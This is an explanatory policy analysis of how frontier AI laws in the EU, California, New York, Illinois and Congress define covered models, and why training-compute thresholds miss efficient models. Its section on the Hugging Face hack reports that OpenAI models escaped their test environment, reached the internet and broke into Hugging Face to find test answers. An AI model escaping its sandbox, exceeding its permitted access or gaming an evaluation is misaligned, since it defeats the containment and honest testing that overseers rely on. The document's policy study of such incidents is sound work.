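A frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the office its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The incident reports and risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

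SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update all three definitions, but the department cannot change them itself, and legislators can ignore its advice. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this.

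In a finding in *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might become dangerous and require further legislation. The finding does not cover frontier models that fall below the threshold.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for overseeing developers and lets that office make rules, but the statute sets the 10^26 threshold.

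Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the kind of requirement California had dropped. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Auditors may produce better evidence for revising the Illinois law, but they will examine only the developers it already covers.

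At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace that figure with its own definition and update it regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished. Congress has considered several bills but has not passed a frontier AI law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025 that also used 10^26. It would have let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval. This would have kept elected politicians responsible but made every update wait for a vote.

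### Caputo's warning

Legislators had good reasons to base their thresholds on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can tell early whether a law applies. Large training runs also require chips, electricity and money that regulators can track, and the expense keeps small firms outside the rules.

Compute also seemed to predict ability. Developers begin by pretraining a model, having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the amount of compute and data used in pretraining and the accuracy of the model's predictions. Models that predicted text more accurately were usually also better at useful tasks.

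Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that this relationship might be ending. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. Developers could therefore increase their data about twentyfold before running out, though much of the remaining text was probably of poor quality. Capabilities were still improving, because companies had found other methods.

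The main new method was reasoning. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more of them. Developers teach it to do this through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and learns from its successes. The computation used for this counts towards a threshold that covers all training, but the model does its reasoning later, when somebody uses it. A customer who lets a model work a hundred times as long on a problem may get a much better answer without adding to the model's training total.

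Caputo expected this to weaken Article 51 of the AI Act in particular. The 10^25 figure formally creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also rely on tests of capability or its own judgment. But it cannot examine every model. Caputo thought officials were implicitly relying on having only a few well-known companies to watch, and that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" implied because it was a definite cutoff. If many companies could reach the limit of what pretraining alone could achieve (his "pretraining frontier") and then improve their models in different ways, officials would not know where to look. He also noted that the Act regulates "models", while the risk was moving towards systems and agents, which combine a model with tools and let it act.

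He considered having regulators count the computing used to run a model as well as to train it, and having cloud companies report unusually large amounts. He admitted that this would be intrusive, and that dangerous use might not need enough computing to stand out. He also considered using sensitive data, such as data for biological research, to trigger duties in narrow fields. He doubted that governments could restrict research ideas for long without harming useful work. He was most positive about expert staff and automated tests, and suggested offering small developers free tests in return for a safety accreditation that might lower their insurance costs.

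Pretraining has held up better than Caputo feared. Charts published by Anthropic and OpenAI show that successive models have continued to predict text more accurately. But he was right on his main point about the law, that training scale would become a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model abilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone cannot show how much each method contributed.

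### Anthropic's statement

The strongest evidence came from a developer, Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the figure.

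*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. This matters for California because its count includes the same work. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26. Developers do not usually publish these totals, and SB 53 does not require them to, so outsiders rely largely on what the company discloses.

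Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the computing needed fell by two-thirds every year, and a certain level of ability took 10^26 operations to reach in the first year. The same level would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A new model with that ability would fall below California's threshold within a year and the EU's within three.

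Old limits on computer exports failed mostly by covering ordinary machines as hardware improved. A limit on training compute can cover too much or too little. As chips get cheaper, harmless or outdated models exceed the limit, while better algorithms let capable models stay under it. Changing the limit can correct one of these errors only by making the other worse.

Developers are already discussing other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is often expressed as perplexity. A model that is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about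 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm lowers the loss for the same number of operations. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make a model much better at writing code or solving scientific problems without changing its pretraining loss. A legal limit based on loss alone would miss much of the progress that compute limits now miss.

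### Duties that remain below 10^26

Consider a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and is as good as any on the market.

In the EU, the model is well above the line of 10^25 operations, so the provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk. If a later model reached the same standard with 8 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply. The model would still qualify under the main test because it would match the most advanced models, and the provider would still have to notify the Commission. That duty is harder to enforce because the provider would first have to judge its own model's abilities, and without official benchmarks it might decide that the model fell short. The Commission would then have to notice and disagree. Even if it never did, the provider would owe the basic duties, and anyone who used the model for a high-risk purpose would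 face the rules on high-risk systems once those applied.

In California, neither model would be a frontier model, so the developer would not have to publish a release report for either one, assess the risk of using it internally or report incidents involving it. The developer's other duties depend on what else it has trained. A company that has also trained a model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, and if its revenue is above $500 million it must keep a published safety framework, though the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The law's protections for employees who report dangers apply to frontier developers and are tied to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

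| | Model's training compute | Developer has another model above 10^26 | Developer has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 5 × 10^25 | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| EU AI Act | 8 × 10^24 | Same duties, but no presumption | Same duties, but no presumption |
| California SB 53 | Either | Duties for the other model only | No duties |

A company whose models all stayed under the compute limit could lead the field and have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that the compute test already covers. New York's act is likely to leave a similar gap, and so is Illinois's, to the extent that it follows California's definitions. General laws on negligence and fraud would still apply. A large developer may also voluntarily apply its published framework to all its models, and the leading companies have commercial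 reasons to do so.

Export rules gave Nvidia a reason to design slightly worse chips for China. An AI developer that uses fewer than 10^26 operations in training does not have to give up anything, because the efficiency that keeps its model below the law's threshold also saves it money.

### The Hugging Face hack

A serious incident in 2026 exposed a different weakness. OpenAI models escaped their testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to a California Assembly hearing paper.

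Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The hack was a break-in at another company that injured nobody, so it did not meet the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Act sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

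This gap came from the list of incidents, so a better measure of capability would not have closed it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The AI Act did better here. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not report an incident that occurs while it is testing an unreleased model, although that is when a developer knows least about how the model will behave.

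### Which update powers officials have used

| Built-in power or duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: change the 10^25 figure | Unused |
| AI Act: designate models below it | Apparently unused |
| AI Act: issue guidelines on its terms | Used in July 2025 |
| SB 53: recommend new definitions every year | First report due 1 January 2027 |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force |
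| US executive order: replace the 10^26 figure | Revoked before completion |

The Commission had little reason to hurry. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and the 10^25 threshold probably still covers the leading models. The more pressing complaint has been that it also covers models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would relieve their developers but bring it closer to models like those Anthropic described. The Commission would do better to set benchmarks, which Article 51 allows, before changing the threshold.

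California has a more urgent problem and a weaker way to address it. Its 10^26 threshold is a strict condition, not a presumption, and officials cannot designate a model that falls below it. Only the Legislature can change the threshold.

The threshold also limits the evidence for changing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that legislators can use later. On paper this comes close to planned adaptation, since the law combines yearly recommendations with ongoing reports from developers. But the reports cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations of compute. As more of the capable models fall below that line, the state will receive less information about the systems it most needs to understand. The paper still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions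 California has to get right as it carries out the law.

After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered a separate study of California's AI safety laws without waiting for the yearly review. His office announced the results on 18 November 2026, six weeks before the Department of Technology's first report was due. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, set by the state and backed by independent testing. It also calls for wider incident reporting, emergency power to shut models down, and authority to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Standards that apply to every company would depend much less on a compute threshold, but they would reach small firms that legislators had twice tried to leave out. Most of these changes would need new legislation, as would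 anything the Department of Technology recommends in January.

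## Which design features frontier AI rules could borrow

California's officials will recommend new definitions in January, and members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals for a frontier AI law. Drafters can borrow features from older laws, though each one has drawbacks.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A compute threshold works only if everyone agrees on what counts as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions a legislature would have to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost compute count? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does their use count as training? If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that stays below it, should the law cover the successor? Each state could answer differently, and companies would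 have a reason to keep their training compute just under the threshold.

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would avoid these questions by regulating companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates banks and insurers partly by their size, because their products change quickly. The leading AI companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, and officials without technical training can keep track of these companies and budgets.

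A law written this way does not need to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when companies constantly adjust their models. A developer could report at set intervals on any dangerous ability it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. The law could also cover risks that are not tied to a particular model, such as a spy stealing the design of a better algorithm.

Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Relabelling the work may be a bigger problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced it in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define the uses of computing that improve AI so that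 companies could agree to limit them. They concede that the simplest robust definition would count all of a company's work. Their own definition excludes some safety and product work, and they accept that it will sometimes count too much. Companies could also relabel work to stay under a spending threshold, so a drafter should probably count total AI spending and set the figure higher.

A developer-based law also misses small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. They still expect the largest developers to need rules of their own.

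Legislators could combine the two approaches by making any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold responsible for all its models and practices. This would modestly change California's law, whose duties for large developers mostly concern their frontier models. The rule would still miss a company with no model above the threshold. The original federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

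### Measuring capability directly

The California Senate passed a capability test in May 2024 as part of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Bullock and colleagues (2024) compare successive versions of the bill in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate's version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model whose training compute could reasonably be expected to make it perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The Assembly removed that alternative, which was meant to avoid missing efficient models, and added the $100 million cost test to avoid covering cheap ones.

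The Senate's wording would probably have covered the efficient models that Anthropic described in December 2026. But because it compared models with a fixed year's standard, it would also have covered a growing number of ordinary models. If algorithms kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds a year, a model built in 2028 could match the 2024 standard with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

A moving standard doesn't need updating as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so older models drop out automatically. The drawback is that a model can leave the category and still be just as able to help someone build a weapon.

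Legislators could also make a compute threshold rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. For a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a very efficient model could still fall below the threshold.

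Capability tests also become outdated, so a statute that named a particular test could be out of date before the first prosecution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20 percent of the results in one research benchmark to mastering it in fifteen months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff, argues more generally that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

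The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual limits changed how capable AI agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be moving. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether the law covered it, unless the law or the regulator set a computing limit for the test.

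Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new duties. Another problem is that tests give their clearest results after training, so a law that relies on them alone applies late. Both problems shrink if an outside body does the testing and the company already owes some basic duties.

### One clause, four versions

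Suppose a law applies to "models trained with more than 10^26 operations". A legislature could write that clause in four ways:

- **Fixed number:** the clause stays as it is.
- **Adjustable number:** an agency may replace 10^26 with another figure.
- **Developer-based:** the law applies to all the models and systems of any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year.
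- **Capability-based:** the law applies to any model that performs, on tests the agency chooses, at least as well as the best models of a year earlier.

Now suppose better methods let developers train strong models with fewer operations. A large developer builds one of the world's best models with 4 × 10^25 operations, and a small rival that spends $300 million a year does nearly as well with 3 × 10^25. A third company uses old methods and needs 9 × 10^25 operations for a much weaker model. The fixed number covers none of these models. An agency could lower an adjustable number to 2 × 10^25, but that would cover the weak model as well as the two strong ones, and none of them would be covered until the change took effect. The developer-based clause covers the large company at once but misses the small rival. The capability-based clause covers only the two strong models, but not until somebody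 has tested them.

The next change is heavy computing at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers once. Another model might need only 10^24 if it reasoned for longer or tried the problem many times. To cover that model, an agency would have to cut the training threshold a hundredfold, which would also bring in many ordinary models that nobody runs this way. The developer-based clause covers the model if a large company made it, but would miss a small developer's model whose customer bought the extra computing. The capability-based clause works if testers let the model use as much computing as a determined user could buy.

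Finally, suppose a company runs hundreds of AI agents as a team, using twenty small models that it trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each. The total is 4 × 10^26, but no single model exceeds 10^26. If the agency lowers the threshold to 10^25, the law covers each model separately, although the danger may come from what they do together. The developer-based clause covers the team if a large developer built it, but not if a smaller firm assembled it from models it had bought or downloaded. The capability-based clause does not cover the team, because it applies only to a "model". It would if legislators added "or system" and testers ran the whole team.

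| Version | Cheaper training | Heavy computing at the time of use | Large teams of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Misses both strong models | Misses the model | Misses the team |
| Adjustable number | Catches both after a rule change, along with the weak model | Catches the model only if the number also covers many ordinary ones | Catches the separate models, not the team |
| Developer-based | Catches the large developer at once, misses the small rival | Catches large developers' models, misses small developers' | Catches large developers' teams, misses those that smaller firms assemble |
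| Capability-based | Catches both once tested | Catches the model if testers allow enough computing | Catches the team only if the clause covers systems |

The developer-based and capability-based versions fail in different cases, so a legislature could use both. Large spenders would have duties from the start, and an agency could designate any other developer whose model did well enough on the agency's tests, much as the European Commission can already designate a model below its threshold. Small firms would then be somewhat unsure whether the agency would designate them.

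Training compute would still be useful as an early warning, though even *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early defence of compute thresholds, called it an imperfect proxy for risk. Officials would also need a way to check the totals developers report, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, existing regimes have no independent technical means of doing so.

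### Power to change the measure, in words a court will accept

If a law lets officials adjust only a number, they can correct the figure but can't replace a bad measure. American officials had this problem with computer exports because the 1997 act specified the measure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI avoided it by telling the Commerce Department to define and update the "set of technical conditions" that triggered reporting. SB 1047, by contrast, let a state agency change only the computing figures.

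A bad measure can also change how companies behave. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. He also cites Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. An agency that could change only the permitted loss could not respond to that shift.

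Since the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws in 2024, Congress has had to grant such a power explicitly. Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with an energy law that regulates "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the judges would decide for themselves which reading was better. If a law covered models "as capable as" a 2024 model without saying who should determine what that meant each year, a company could challenge any figure an agency announced. Even an explicit power to set "the quantity of training compute" might not let the agency count the compute used to run a model after training.

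The safer wording authorises a named agency to define "frontier model" and lists the measures the agency may use, including spending, test results and computing power used at any stage. The law should also state the harms it aims to prevent, because the criteria Congress wrote into the universal service law helped that law survive in court.

A broad power also lets a hostile administration define the category so narrowly that it covers nobody. The statute could prevent this by covering a minimum group, such as the developers above the spending threshold, and letting the agency add to that group but not reduce it.

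An agency with explicit authority can still be slow to change its rules. Bullock and colleagues estimate that a federal rule can take from several months to several years to go from proposal to final text, and White House review typically adds several months for important rules. Congress can shorten the comment period, exempt some changes from review or set a deadline. It should use these options selectively, because comments help officials find mistakes and give the public a say.

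### Two speeds and an expiring number

Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI law could let some parts change faster than others. An agency could quickly update the thresholds, approved tests and list of reportable incidents, while the legislature would decide which kinds of harm the law addresses and what the penalties are. The incident list should be one of the parts that can change quickly, because a gap in California's list kept the Hugging Face hack outside the state's law.

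Rules should also take effect faster when they tighten requirements than when they loosen them. A tighter rule could take effect at once and lapse after, say, six months unless the agency confirmed it after hearing objections. A looser rule could take effect only after the agency had received comments. Companies would sometimes have to comply with a hasty rule for half a year, so tightening rules immediately makes sense only for inexpensive duties such as testing and reporting.

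A legislature can also let a threshold expire without ending the law. The final version of SB 1047 would have replaced its 10^26 figure on 1 January 2027 with one set by a state agency. If the agency had not acted by then, the old figure would have stayed in force. That fallback would have prevented a gap, but it would also have removed much of the pressure on the agency to act, as emergency powers did for Congress when the American export law lapsed.

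A better fallback would be one that nobody wanted to keep for long. For example, if the agency missed its deadline, the law could apply to every model from any developer above the spending threshold. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish, though they might fairly complain that the law was punishing them for the agency's delay. The fallback would have to be workable, because it might last for years.

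### Case-by-case evidence and regular reviews

Since 1902, licensing has let American regulators of biologics ask for new kinds of evidence without a new statute. Two current proposals in Congress borrow this idea (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let officials require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow.

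Licensing suits medicines better than AI models because a medicine stays much the same after approval. Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that companies update their models almost weekly. Requiring approval for every update would be unworkable, and if only a "new model" needed approval, companies would have a reason to call everything an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest tying disclosure to any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whatever the company calls it. A regulator could use the same test to decide when a company needs fresh approval. Applying it would take judgment, so the regulator would need skilled staff and a deadline for answering.

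Reviews also need evidence. American air-quality limits changed partly because Congress paid for research that the next review could use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

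These measurements would help a regulator, but in this case the regulated company chose them. A law could require the same figures from every large developer, let the regulator add others, and set a date by which officials must use them to confirm or change the rules. Developers could pay for this through fees, as drug companies do. But drug companies also negotiate the FDA's performance goals, and an AI law should not let developers negotiate what evaluators examine.

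### Who should adapt the rules

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it reclassified broadband in 2015, wants Congress to create an independent expert agency with continuing authority to adapt its oversight. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which the FCC carried out through more than 100 rule-makings and other actions. He advises regulating how powerful companies behave, because legislators cannot predict the technology. The agency would first ensure that competitors could get computing power and models on fair terms, then address safety, civil rights and consumer protection. He thinks nobody can address those issues while the systems are closed to inspection.

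Wheeler's main concern is market power, so his plan is less useful against catastrophic risk. Giving more firms access to a powerful model may increase both competition and the number of people who could misuse it. He makes access subject to security and safety protections, but an agency would often have to choose between competition and safety.

*The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute volume, presents opposing lessons from the Act. Mark Jamison, its editor, argues that the Act worked where it removed barriers and failed where it tried to manage competition, for example by making telephone companies share their networks. He predicts that an AI agency's rules would freeze a changing industry in place. Adam Thierer adds that the internet grew quickly because Congress aimed most of the Act at older industries. But Reed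 Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, calls for a bipartisan AI commission modelled partly on the FCC.

The contributors agree that new technology quickly made the Act's categories, such as local and long-distance calls, outdated. They disagree about whether a regulator would have done better with more discretion or with fewer responsibilities. The economist John Mayo points out that the Act coincided with the arrival of the internet and mobile phones, which makes its effects hard to isolate. That weakens the evidence on both sides. Jamison and Thierer judge the law mainly by investment, competition and innovation, and a policy can do well on those measures while making a rare disaster more likely.

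Ball distrusts a central regulator for different reasons. Professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, would lobby it to slow the technology down. Governments are slow to adopt new tools, and Congress has underfunded even the bureau that runs the popular controls on AI chips. In his 2025 proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, so better standards could replace worse ones without a change in the law.

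Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the people who most want binding rules doubt that companies will restrain themselves. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports insisted that government must set the standards. ARI also says that all three leading companies weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two years. That is an advocacy group's interpretation, but it is relevant because developers could decline to join Ball's scheme.

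According to an article in Lawfare, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a private body that would write and enforce rules under a government supervisor. Every frontier developer would have to obey it, and could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Unlike Ball's plan, it would not let developers choose whether to join, and rule-makers would not compete.

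Martin Skladany, a law professor, would rely less on these bodies. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, he proposes statutes that change automatically when something measurable happens. If AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise on a sliding scale. Other policies would start if it created jobs. Safety duties would grow as models became more powerful. Legislators could act before they knew how AI would develop, and companies could see in advance which rules each development would trigger.

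The plan is most convincing where a reliable measure exists outside the industry, as with unemployment, although the statistics would not prove that AI was responsible. It is weaker where the trigger is an AI benchmark, because benchmarks become less useful over time. Legislators can also write conditional rules only for futures they have imagined. The British Parliament banned one method of cloning in 1990, and scientists later used another to make Dolly the sheep. An automatic statute would still need someone with the power to correct its measures.

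### Where the analogies break down

The older regimes had more time to adapt to new technology. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Officials took thirteen months to replace the link-speed limit on AI chips, which was quick by past standards. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall as much in that time as it previously did in more than seven years. Loss is only one measure, and the faster trend may not last. Even so, 18 months looks like a long wait for most of the SAFE AI Act's measures to begin, though its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Reviews every four or five years suit air pollution, but they could work for an AI law only if officials could also act between reviews.

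A general-purpose model also has many uses. The FDA approves a medicine for particular conditions, and the FCC could ask whether a service carried messages or processed them, but a general-purpose model has no single function to classify. Regulating each use separately can spread the burden widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions such as hiring. They think its wording could have applied to an employer who simply advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Laws on medical devices or lending can still handle the risks of particular uses, but they are poorly suited to a model that deceives its own developer.

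Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards, whereas a manufacturer can withdraw a contaminated serum and a telephone company can change its service for everyone. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI while people use it, and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen. Most depend on a provider that runs the model and cooperates. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often cheaply. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risks, but said this could change. The closest precedent is encryption, where American officials eventually stopped trying to license the publication of source code. For open models, an amendment can affect only models released after it, so any testing has to come before publication.

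AI expertise is concentrated in the regulated companies. Government scientists could test antitoxin themselves, but AI developers hold the most capable models, the computing needed to test them and many of the people who understand them. This gap is not permanent. Ball, who is sceptical of government regulation, accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able staff, and the British one has found weaknesses in standard tests. But an agency that has to ask a company what to measure will struggle to tell when the measure has failed.

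Checking compliance abroad is harder still. Inspectors can count power stations or refrigerant factories, but outsiders can see much less of a training run. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that this verification problem separates advanced AI from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, though he considers regulating AI applications at home broadly feasible. His argument is strongest against treaties that limit training. A domestic law can require access to a company's records and staff, but however well it is drafted, it cannot require this of a developer in a country that refuses to allow it.
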